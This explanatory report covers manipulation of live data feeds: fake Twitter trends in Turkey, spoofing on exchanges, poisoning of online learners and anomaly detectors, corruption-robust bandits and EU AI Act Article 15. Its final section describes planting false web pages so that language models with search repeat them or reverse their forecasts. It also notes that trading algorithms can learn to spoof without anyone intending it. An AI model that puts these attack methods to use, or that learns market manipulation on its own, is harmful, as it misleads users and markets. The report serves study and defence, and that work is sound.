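Elmas and colleagues found 32,895 trends that had been attacked between June 2015 and September 2019, and about 108,000 accounts that had taken part. These fake trends made up 6.6% of all the trends in Turkey's top 50, but they were much more common higher on the list, where people would see them. In the summer of 2019, they averaged 27% of the trends that reached Turkey's top ten each day and 47% of those that reached the top five. The share in the top five peaked at 68%, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. Many Turkish fakes also reached the worldwide list, where they made up about 20% of the top ten.

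These figures are probably too low, since a 1% sample misses small attacks. The estimate that 95% of attacks succeeded may be too high for the same reason, because an attack too weak to produce a trend might also have been too weak to detect. The evidence that the attacks caused the trends is stronger. In about 91% of cases, deleted posts made up at least half of all posts on the subject before it reached the list.

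The accounts promoted keywords for many different groups. Those from 2019 included more than 1,400 advertisements for betting sites, along with appeals for jobs and political slogans. One network of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the governing party and 80 for its main rival, which suggests that the operators were selling a service rather than campaigning themselves.

Fake trends could be cheap. Elmas and colleagues cite a 2020 BBC report that one in Saudi Arabia cost about £150, and a 2013 report that Twitter charged $200,000 to promote a trend officially for a day. The prices are from different years and may be from different countries, but the gap is wide enough to explain the demand for fake trends.

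Some fake trends also outlasted the deleted posts that created them. In September 2018, an attack put a slogan meaning "Syrians get out" on Turkey's trending list. Real users then argued about it, journalists covered the argument, and several academic papers described the slogan as a spontaneous expression of public feeling.

### Twitter's response

Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the attacks in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter first acknowledged them and later said it would pass the details to the relevant team. The attacks were still going on in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), a follow-up study, describes the same method, with the same accounts used in repeated attacks.

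By July 2020, about 45% of the accounts in the study had disappeared, roughly 28,000 of them because Twitter had suspended them. But suspending a stolen account also shuts out its owner. In a sample of 1,031 accounts, almost half appeared to be in normal use by real people, and the researchers suspected that most of these had been stolen. Of the 13 owners they contacted, some didn't know that anyone else was using their account, while others knew but didn't think it was worth the trouble to stop it.

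A simpler remedy would be to leave deleted posts out of the calculation. The sellers would then have to keep their posts online until the keyword reached the list, and in that time account owners could notice the posts and other users could report them. Elmas and colleagues also suggest lowering a trend's rank for every deleted post. Unlike ignoring deleted posts, this would let a political opponent bury a genuine trend by posting its keyword and then deleting the posts.

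The detection rule would be easy to defeat now. It recognised lists of random words, which the sellers used because a program could not yet write short, sensible posts about a new keyword at low cost. Language models can now write such posts cheaply. The timing is harder to disguise, because hundreds of accounts still have to post within a few minutes of each other to produce a sudden rise.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

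On a financial exchange, the order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders use it to gauge supply and demand. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead those traders. Someone who wants to sell at a higher price can place large buy orders just below the highest current offer to buy. Other traders infer strong demand and offer more. The spoofer sells to them and then cancels the buy orders. This can all take less than a second.

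Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010, but it is hard to identify because honest traders cancel orders too. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on the Nasdaq exchange, half of them within a second. Spoofing differs from honest cancellation in the trader's intention, which the order book doesn't show. Charging a fee for every cancellation would make spoofing more expensive, but it would also penalise market makers, who update their offers constantly.

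### What traders lose by reading the order book

Wang, Hoang and colleagues measured the damage from spoofing by simulating markets with 28 or 65 ordinary traders and one spoofer. Every trader had an imprecise idea of the asset's value. Some based their offers only on that, while others, the learners, also used the order book to estimate which offers would succeed.

A learner who wants to buy at a price P estimates the chance of success as

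A / (A + R).

A learner that wants to buy at price P estimates its chance of success as A / (A + R). A is the number of recent completed purchases at or below P, plus the number of offers to sell at or below P. R is the number of offers to buy at or above P that nobody accepted. If A is 6 and R is 2, the estimated chance is 75%. If a spoofer adds the equivalent of ten unaccepted buy orders at or above P, the estimate drops to 33%, so the learner offers more. Learners that want to sell make the opposite calculation, and the fake demand leads them to ask for more.

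The spoofer in the simulation keeps an order for 200 units just below the best buy offer. The other traders deal in single units, and the spoofer can cancel and replace the order instantly, so it never has to buy anything. Genuine buy orders total only 12 units on average in the smaller market and 30 in the larger. The fake order makes up about 94% of the buy side in the smaller market and 87% in the larger, a far larger majority than the fake phones had.

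Spoofing reduced the learners' combined gains from trade by an average of 184 in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones. Traders who ignored the order book gained 19 and 40, because they could trade with others who had been misled. The learners' losses were small compared with the total possible gains of about 18,400 and 43,500. Spoofing added even less to the spoofer's own profit. In a version where the spoofer bought one unit, pushed up the price and then sold, spoofing raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller markets, though a real spoofer would trade far more than one unit.

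### When to ignore the order book

These are the losses if traders don't change their approach. Wang, Hoang and colleagues also looked for equilibria, where no trader could do better by switching to another available strategy. The table gives the share of traders who still learned from the order book in some of these markets. Where it lists two figures, the researchers found two equilibria.

| Traders | Changes in the asset's value | Traders' own information | Learners without spoofing | Learners with spoofing |
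|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Small | Poor | 100% | 87% |
| 28 | Medium | Good | 58% or 0% | 0% |
| 28 | Large | Good | 0% | 0% |
| 65 | Small | Poor | 94% | 80% or 74% |
| 65 | Medium | Good | 57% | 50% or 41% |
| 65 | Large | Medium | 37% or 32% | 0% |

Traders do better to ignore the order book when they already have good information, when there are few other traders to learn from, and when the asset's value changes so fast that old orders are out of date. Spoofing makes the order book worth ignoring in more markets. In most markets, however, many traders still benefit from learning from it, so a spoofer has people to mislead.

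Traders can also lose more by ignoring the order book than by being misled by it. In the last market in the table, traders' total gains fell by about 5% once they had all stopped learning from the order book, while learners' direct loss from spoofing averaged about half a percent across the larger markets. In some large markets where traders had poor information, however, spoofing did not reduce total gains.

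Exchanges could make spoofing harder by hiding the best few prices on each side of the order book. A spoofer would then have to place fake orders further from the prices that matter, without seeing how many genuine orders were ahead of them. In the simulations, hiding one or two price levels usually left the order book useful to traders that learned from it, while hiding four could make it worthless to them when the asset's value changed quickly. The protection against spoofing outweighed the loss of information in markets with medium-sized changes in value. Spoofers could uncover the hidden prices by placing small test orders, but they needed so many, and risked so many unwanted trades, that doing so wasn't worthwhile.

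Traders can also protect themselves. Learners who ignored one price level just behind the best offers did almost as well in honest markets and avoided fake orders at that level, though a spoofer could respond by moving to a different one. Learners also did better, with or without spoofing, when they adjusted the final price by a random amount to correct for errors in the estimated chances.

Other simulations support the idea that the effect of spoofing depends on the share of orders that are fake. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), traders who used the order book to predict prices lost more as the fake orders grew larger, up to a limit, and the spoofer earned less from small fake orders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity*, found that spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm to others in markets with plenty of genuine trading.

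Trading programs might also spoof without anyone planning it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue that learning algorithms can discover sequences of orders that mislead the market, and that conditions on Nasdaq favour this. Such orders would mislead other traders in the same way, but a law that depends on the intention to cancel would be hard to apply.

### Sarao and the flash crash

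The best-known spoofing case concerns Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from Hounslow in west London. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about a trillion dollars in value and quickly recovered. Prosecutors alleged that shortly beforehand Sarao had used a program to place about $200 million of orders that appeared to bet on a fall. According to Wang, Hoang and colleagues, he was accused of replacing or changing the orders 19,000 times before cancelling them.

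British police arrested him in April 2015 at the request of the United States. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a related settlement described by the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, including the day of the crash, and attempting to do so tens of thousands of times. NDTV reports that he admitted making at least $12.8 million illegally.

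The settlement proposed sanctions of more than $38 million, about three times Sarao's profit from spoofing. If money is the only consideration, a penalty of three times the profit deters a trader only if the chance of being caught is more than one in three. Sarao also faced prison, but in January 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, the government used his information to reprogram its detection software, and prosecutors then charged more than a dozen other people with spoofing.

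Whether he helped to cause the crash is disputed. The CFTC blamed his orders for a significant imbalance in the order book that day. His lawyers said experts had ruled out his trading as the cause, and Fortune (2016) reports that Quentin Purdy, the British judge who ruled on his extradition, also doubted the role prosecutors attributed to him. Wang, Hoang and colleagues note that later research has also cast doubt on his role.

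Sarao's guilty plea doesn't settle whether he caused the crash, because someone can move a price without causing a crash. Purdy pointed out that the US case covered about 400 trading days, of which 6 May was only one. If Sarao's methods had been enough to crash the market, similar crashes should have happened more often. His methods could still have made a fall worse when the market was already unstable, which would fit both the CFTC's finding and the absence of similar crashes on the other days.

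## Corrupting a model that keeps learning after deployment

In a system that keeps learning from its data feed, a false reading can affect decisions long after it arrives. For example, a spoofer's order stops misleading traders soon after the spoofer cancels it, but if a trading program has already trained on the order, cancelling it doesn't reverse the change to the program's parameters.

How long the effect lasts depends on what the system observes next. In an exponential average, the error fades at a fixed rate, but a model with many parameters may keep it indefinitely. Suppose a bank's fraud model predicts risk as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is the size of a purchase and x₂ is 1 for purchases from one small shop and 0 otherwise. In online learning with squared error, each example changes θ₂ by an amount proportional to x₂, so purchases from other shops don't change it. If a fraudster makes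 a series of small, honest purchases at the shop, the model learns to predict low risk there, and θ₂ isn't corrected until the model is trained on fraud at that shop.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attacker as someone steering the model with a long series of small actions. At each step t, the world produces a genuine example z_t. The attacker sees it and replaces it with a_t, and the learner updates its parameters:

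θ_(t+1) = f(θ_t, a_t).

Here f is the learner's update rule, such as a gradient step. The attacker's cost at each step is

λ × (distance of the model from the target) + (size of the change from z_t to a_t),

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the target. The target can be a particular set of parameters, anything far from a good model, or a model that goes wrong only on chosen examples. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of these costs, with each later step worth β times the one before.

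The attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and every example so far, but not the future examples or the distribution they come from. This matters because each change also affects the model that the next example will update.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has a single parameter s, its estimate of a journey time. It is an exponential average with α = 0.1, and every genuine reading is 10 minutes. An attacker wants s to be 20 and sends a reading of a, at a cost per step of

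(20 − s)² + (a − 10)².

If the attacker sends the same a every time, s eventually settles at a. A patient attacker therefore minimizes the cost per step by sending a = 15, halfway to the target. The cost is then 50 per step, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

A short-sighted attacker considers only the next estimate. Raising the reading by a minute raises that estimate by just 0.1 minutes, which seems too little to justify a larger push, so the attacker sends 11.0 and s never gets past 10.9. But a push also raises later estimates, and its total effect is 1/α, or ten, times its effect on the next one. An attacker who considers only the next estimate but multiplies the effect on it by ten also ends up at 15.

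| Attacker | First reading sent | Final estimate | Final cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Counts the next estimate once | 11.0 | 10.9 | 83 |
| Counts the next estimate ten times | 19.1 | 15.0 | 50 |
| Plans the whole future | 16.9 | 15.0 | 50 |

The planner starts with a larger push than it needs later, because moving the estimate early pays off in every step that follows.

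### What ignorance of the future costs

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Their planning attacker used past examples to estimate future ones, planned up to 100 steps ahead, made only the first change, and then planned again. In one test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of data at −1 and 1, and the attacker tried to move the learner's estimates to −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 with a short-sighted attack and 1,265 with planning. An attacker that knew all the future data achieved 1,256, less than 1% better.

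They then tested the attacks on ten real data sets. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven where it could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and an attack policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning did better. The short-sighted attacker achieved little on any of them.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the cost of not knowing the distribution. Let ε be the total absolute difference between the true distribution and the attacker's estimate of it, and let G be the highest possible cost of one step. Ignorance then adds at most

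βGε/(1 − β)²

to the attacker's total cost. If the examples come from a fixed, finite set, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n observations, so an attacker can improve simply by watching the feed.

The bound is very loose. With β = 0.99, as in the experiments, it equals 9,900Gε, but a strategy's total cost can never exceed 100G, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 1%. With 100 possible examples, the formula requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee an ε that small with 95% confidence. The attackers in the real-data tests started with 1,000 observations, and most did nearly as well as if they had known the future.

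These attackers could alter every example and faced no filter. Someone with 20 fake phones has much less control.

### Where accuracy collapses

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, solve a version of the problem exactly. In their set-up, a "teacher" gives each example its correct label, an attacker moves the label some way towards a false one, and a "student" model learns from the result. C is the price of changing labels, so a low C means a strong attack. For a linear student that learns from large batches of examples, the final position is

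d = 1/(C + 1),

where d = 0 is the correct model and d = 1 is the attacker's target. The journey-time example is the case C = 1, which gives d = 0.5.

The learning rate η does not appear in this formula, but it sets how long the student takes to reach the result the formula gives, roughly D/η updates for a model with D inputs, or 50 in the main simulations. A lower learning rate therefore delays the damage from a sustained attack without reducing it. The delay is useful if someone notices the attack in time.

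The result is more dramatic when the model gives yes-or-no answers and the attacker wants to reverse them all. The student's output is then 1 − 2d times the correct output, and its answer depends only on the sign of that output.

| Price of changing labels, C | d | Output as a multiple of the correct one | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 100% |
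| 0.9 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0% |

An operator who monitors only the share of correct answers would see no problem until the attack was strong enough to reverse all of them. Monitoring the size of the outputs would reveal the attack earlier, because the outputs shrink steadily as the attack gets stronger.

Small batches help the attacker. With C = 1, an attacker who looks one step ahead moves the average student to d = 0.75 if it learns from one example at a time, 0.55 with batches of ten and 0.5 with very large batches. Here the attacker changes every label in a batch by the same proportion, so smaller batches allow more precise changes. If the attacker can change each label differently, d is 0.75 for any batch size.

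Limiting the attacker's access helps the defender. If the attacker can reach only a share ρ of the examples in a large batch, C effectively rises to C/ρ. With C = 1 and access to 10% of the examples, d falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

Margiotta and colleagues found that looking one step ahead was almost as good as knowing the future. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but Margiotta and colleagues multiply the weight on the next step by about D/η, the number of updates a change lasts. The factor of ten did the same in the journey-time example. An effective attack can therefore need very little computing power.

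They also attacked four kinds of image classifier on real pictures, and accuracy fell abruptly in all of them. In the two largest, only the final layer was still learning. None of the classifiers had any defence against poisoning.

### Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector keeps a baseline of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when something departs too far from it. If the detector retrains on whatever it has accepted, an attacker can shift the baseline in steps that each look normal.

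Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this kind of attack on traffic data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector found the four patterns that best explained how traffic varied across the network's links, and raised an alarm when too much of a measurement did not fit them. For a week before flooding a victim with traffic, the simulated attacker added meaningless traffic, called chaff, along the same route, mostly when the route was already busy. The detector learned to treat surges on that route as normal. When the chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the share of floods the detector missed rose from 4% to 24%.

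A gradual attack worked better. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, call this the Boiling Frog method. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged, but each week's added traffic only had to get past a detector that the previous week's added traffic had already shifted.

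Their defence replaces variance, which a few extreme measurements can dominate, with a measure of spread based on medians, and uses a different alarm threshold. They report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector and that performance on clean traffic hardly changed.

Some detectors may be harder to corrupt. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found in *Can't Boil This Frog* that neural-network detectors that retrain in use, built for industrial control systems, were fairly robust to poisoning.

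### How far an attacker can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate the limits for a very simple detector. It keeps the average of past observations as its centre, accepts anything within a radius r, and updates the centre with what it accepted. The attacker's best strategy is to place every point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the behaviour the attacker wants the detector to eventually accept.

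Suppose the detector starts with n observations and the attacker supplies all new ones. If the detector keeps all observations, i new points move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/n (an exponential average with α = 1/n), i points move the centre by i/n radii. The table shows how many points are needed to move the centre when n = 1,000.

| Distance to move the centre | Full memory | Fixed weight |
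|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A constant false reading can't push an exponential average past that reading. A detector whose boundary moves with its centre has no such limit, because the attacker can place each new point a little further out. If the centre is an average of all past points, moving it far takes a very large number of false points, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to real change.

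Genuine observations change the picture. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points and the centre has moved D radii. On average, each new point moves the centre outwards by ν/n because of the attacker and back by (1 − ν)D/n because of genuine observations. The two cancel when

D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can never move the centre more than about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it a whole radius, the attacker must control half the data. Fake identities are therefore valuable to an attacker, because they raise ν, the attacker's share of the data.

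The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all genuine observations. Once the boundary has moved far enough to exclude some of them, those observations no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule, under which the detector reloads a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while if the share of false alarms exceeds a limit. With ν = 5% and a limit of 1%, the maximum movement is still only about 0.06 radii.

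Without such limits, the attack was practical. Kloft and Laskov tested it on real web requests with a detector that held 250 of them. To get an attack accepted, they had to replace at most about 88 requests, or 35% of the 250. In some cases the detector accepted the attack without any poisoning.

### Frequent and rare attacks

Continual learning means training a model on successive batches of data, called tasks, usually without access to the earlier ones. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) examine when such a model can still approach the right answer as the number of tasks T grows. They study a common family of methods that penalise large changes from the previous model.

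| Tasks poisoned | Size of each change | Changes push in a consistent direction | Model approaches the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited or unlimited | Yes | No guarantee |
| A constant share | Unlimited | No | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, with checks |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Yes |

The first row covers much of what happens on commercial feeds. Someone who buys fake plays every day poisons a constant share of the data, always in the same direction. A model can't distinguish this from a real change in taste using the data alone. The harm can still be limited even where there is "no guarantee". Kloft and Laskov's detector, for example, never returns to its true centre under a steady attack, but the error stays small if the attacker's share is small.

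Rare attacks are easier to handle. A large jump in the parameters is suspicious, but it could be a poisoned task pulling a good model away or a clean task pulling a poisoned model back. Hu and Duan deal with this by calculating a score from the last two updates, with the influence of everything before them removed. If the score is too high, the system discards both updates. In a linear model trained on T tasks, K of them poisoned, the remaining error scales as K²/T, so if the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the model needs four times as many tasks in total to reach the same accuracy.

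The test used image data divided into 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned. The score detected every attack, both on a linear layer on top of a pretrained network and on a small network trained from scratch. With the pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

### One poisoned task

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage an attacker can do by poisoning a single task, without seeing the model and using only standard image distortions such as blur. The most damaging version distorts the images in only half of the categories, so the model learns to separate categories by the blur and ignores the objects in the pictures.

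In one test, a model learned ten image categories in five tasks, and the attacker distorted one of the two categories in the third task. The table gives final accuracy.

| Training method | Data | Categories from earlier tasks | Categories from later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | Clean | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| All data at once | Poisoned | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Task by task | Clean | 62.3% | 63.9% |
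| Task by task | Poisoned | 43.8% | 50.2% |

The attack damaged categories that the attacker had never touched when the model trained task by task, but not when it trained on everything together. The effect varies between learning methods. With a second method, accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 11.6% to 3.7%, but accuracy on later tasks rose slightly.

The attacker also has to poison nearly all the data they can access. On a larger dataset with 100 categories, distorting every image in half of a task's categories did far more damage than distorting 80% of those images.

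### Adversarial training on streaming learners

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data so that a model learns to cope with them. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested it on five streaming learners, all decision trees or groups of trees, that classify network traffic from internet-connected devices. For each batch, the defence added a second copy with the same kind of corruption that the attacker used. The table shows accuracy when the attacker swapped labels.

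| Learner | Clean data, ordinary training | Clean data, adversarial training | All labels swapped, ordinary training | All labels swapped, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 90% | 43% | 6% | 54% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 94% | 11% | 6% | 91% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94% | 94% | 6% | 70% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

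The design of the defence probably explains the 91%. If the attacker has swapped every label, swapping them again in the second copy restores the correct ones. On clean data, the same step adds a wrong label for every right one, which would explain the fall from 94% to 11%.

In the more realistic case, an attacker swaps 40% of the labels. Adversarial training then helped only one of the five learners, Leveraging Bagging, raising its accuracy from 19% to 30%. The other four did worse with adversarial training.

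Even the ordinary results look better than they are, because about 94% of the examples seem to belong to one class. Three of the learners have exactly the accuracy and precision of a program that always answers with that class. These figures don't support using adversarial training against label swapping on a live feed, although Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that it is effective. A second attack, which added noise to the measurements, did little harm to most of the ordinary learners, so there was less damage to prevent.

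### Defences and their cost in adaptation speed

Every defence for a learning system delays or discards some of what the system could have learned.

**Checking against a trusted set.** The operator tests each update on data that the attacker can't reach, and rejects it if performance falls. Pawlak and colleagues point out that operators often test on part of each new batch instead, so if the batch is poisoned, the test data are too, and the accuracy looks reasonable. A trusted set also goes out of date. When lockdowns emptied the roads in 2020, a traffic model that had adapted correctly would have done badly on a test using the previous month's journeys.

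**Delaying adoption.** The system can wait before it trains on new data, so that complaints, refunds or deletions can expose false examples first. A model that waited an hour, for example, could have left out most of the quickly deleted posts behind Turkey's fake trends. Waiting reduces accuracy, however, and the loss is greater when the world changes faster. For a quantity that moves in random steps, waiting for d readings adds dλ to the variance of the estimate's error, where λ is again the variance of the steps relative to that of the reading errors. With a wait of three readings, the best filter's error variance rises from 0.095 to 0.125 when λ = 0.01, but from 0.62 to 3.62 when λ = 1. Waiting also doesn't help if no new evidence arrives in the meantime.

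The operator can save the model before each update and roll back to the saved version if the update looks poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues tested a poisoning detector on a collection of tasks, 8% of which were poisoned. It caught 80% of the simpler attacks and 60% of those that distorted half of the categories. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% for the simpler attack and 86.2% for the harder one, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 92% of the time. Based on these figures, out of 100 tasks under the harder attack, the system would correctly discard about five poisoned ones and wrongly discard about 11 clean ones. Hu and Duan's check can also discard clean updates, because it removes two even if only one was poisoned.

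A stronger penalty on changes to the model limits how much a poisoned batch can harm later learning. When Pawlak and colleagues raised the penalty tenfold, the loss of accuracy on later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4, but the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1.

### Bandit algorithms with a corruption budget

Some systems learn only about the options they choose. An advertising system, for example, finds out whether people click on an advertisement only by showing it. Algorithms for this problem are called bandit algorithms, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for slot machines. They try each option, estimate its payoff and gradually stop using the worse ones.

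A few false clicks at the start can have a lasting effect. Suppose people click on advertisement A 5% of the time and advertisement B 4%. The system shows each 1,000 times, and someone adds 50 false clicks to B. B's click rate now appears to be 9%, so the system drops A and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Over the next million showings, it loses about 10,000 clicks.

An algorithm can allow for this with a corruption budget, B_max, which is the largest total number of false clicks it should withstand. After n showings of each advertisement, that many false clicks can change the difference between the observed rates by at most B_max/n. The algorithm should therefore drop an option only if the observed difference is larger than this, plus a margin for ordinary noise. If the true difference is Δ, false clicks can reduce the observed one to Δ − B_max/n, so leaving noise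 aside, the algorithm needs

n > 2B_max/Δ.

With a budget of 50 and a difference of one percentage point, it must show each advertisement 10,000 times before dropping either. Showing B that often loses about 100 clicks, twice the budget, compared with the 10,000 lost above.

This simple version requires the operator to guess the budget. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme removed that requirement in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2018). Their algorithm runs several copies of the learner at different speeds, and the slower copies receive a smaller random share of the data. A copy that receives one showing in 50 also receives only about one in 50 false clicks, so its conclusions are more reliable and override those of the faster copies. The total loss grows in proportion to the amount of corruption.

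The drawback is again slower adaptation. The guarantee also holds only if the best option stays the best. If people grow tired of A, an algorithm that has already dropped B won't detect that B has become the better choice.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. For example, a lender that learns only from the loans it approves never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

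A feedback loop of this kind can arise without an attacker. A separate paragraph of the article covers deliberate manipulation and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model go wrong. The article does not specify how much accuracy or speed a developer should give up for this protection.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, but not ordinary music recommendation or advertising. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

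## Planting text for systems that read live news and web pages

Text can be a live feed too. Some trading programs buy and sell based on headlines, and many language models search the web before they answer. Anyone who can publish a page that these systems read can try to change what they decide.

### The false headlines of 2013 and 2025

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account posted "Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured", according to KQED. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* says the Dow Jones index fell by 143.5 points, or 0.98%, and the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value within three minutes. Prices returned to normal after about five minutes, according to GlobalPost's *Dow plunges after AP Twitter account hacked* (2016).

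The message was deliberately false. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that phishing attempts on AP's network preceded the hack, and *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) attributes the hack to a group called the Syrian Electronic Army. This doesn't establish that the hackers were trying to move share prices.

On 7 April 2025, a false headline said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. The S&P 500, which had opened down 4.7%, climbed until it was up 3.4%, then fell when the White House denied the story. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports a gain of $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. and a loss of $2.5 trillion by 10:41. Some of the gain may have come before the headline spread, since Walter Bloomberg, the account that made it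 famous, posted it around 10:13.

This episode shows how strongly markets can react to false text, but nobody has proved that the headline was deliberate manipulation. Euronews traced the earliest post it could find to an account with about 800 followers. According to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), the claim apparently came from one person's misreading of a comment by Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser.

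It is also unclear how much of either price move came from programs. Axios notes that many investors use software that scans headlines for signals to buy or sell. But people reacted too, with traders cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange in 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025).

### How a language model uses live pages

When a language model searches before answering, it turns the question into one or more search queries. A search program then ranks passages against each query. It usually converts both into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, and sometimes it also matches words. The highest-ranked passages go into the model's prompt.

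A planted page affects the system only if it ranks high enough to be included in the model's prompt. Its influence then depends on how the model was trained and what else the prompt contains.

### Subjects with few pages

Early in 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, based on a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site doesn't get much traffic. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers at the top of Google Search, and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, according to Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, and some of the other chatbots' answers noted that the article might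 be a joke.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this subject, which makes its search results easy to dominate. The search programs had little else to return, and the models had learned nothing in training that contradicted the page. This was a single test on a joke subject, so it doesn't show how often such pages succeed.

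*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured how competing pages change the effect of planted text. Lu and Zhang used 500 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known and planted false articles in an archive of 17.4 million news stories. Five planted articles arguing for "yes" raised the forecast probability by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The increase was 26 points if one of them ranked first in the search results, 8 points if the best rank was between 7 and 20, and about zero if the search found none. When planted articles made up at least three quarters of what the model kept, the increase was 39 points.

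As with fake phones on a quiet street, the planted pages' share of the coverage of a subject matters more than their total number. Five false pages are a majority if the subject has only four genuine ones. Even a heavily covered subject may have few pages that address a particular question, and an attacker can write an article that addresses it exactly. In Lu and Zhang's test, the model rated the relevance of the planted articles at 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for the genuine ones.

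Selecting documents more strictly can make a forecaster more vulnerable to planted articles. One forecaster kept up to ten documents, of which 4.1 on average were false, while a stricter version kept up to five, of which 3.7 were false. The stricter version made better forecasts when nobody interfered, but the planted articles shifted its forecasts slightly more.

### What one false article does to a forecast

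Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested newer models on 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets. For each question they wrote one false news report that supported a chosen direction. In the first test they put it at the top of the prompt with four genuine passages.

The false article reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. Sports forecasts reversed least often, at 51%, compared with 88% for politics. When the share-price questions were run again without the article, 17% of the forecasts reversed by chance. The false article changed 64% of decisions on share prices, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same place.

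In that comparison, each false article reported an event that bore directly on the question, while the genuine articles were other news from the same weeks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that false reports influence models more than true ones. A true report of an equally dramatic event might have changed just as many forecasts, and it should have. The models were vulnerable because they had no way to check whether the reported events had happened.

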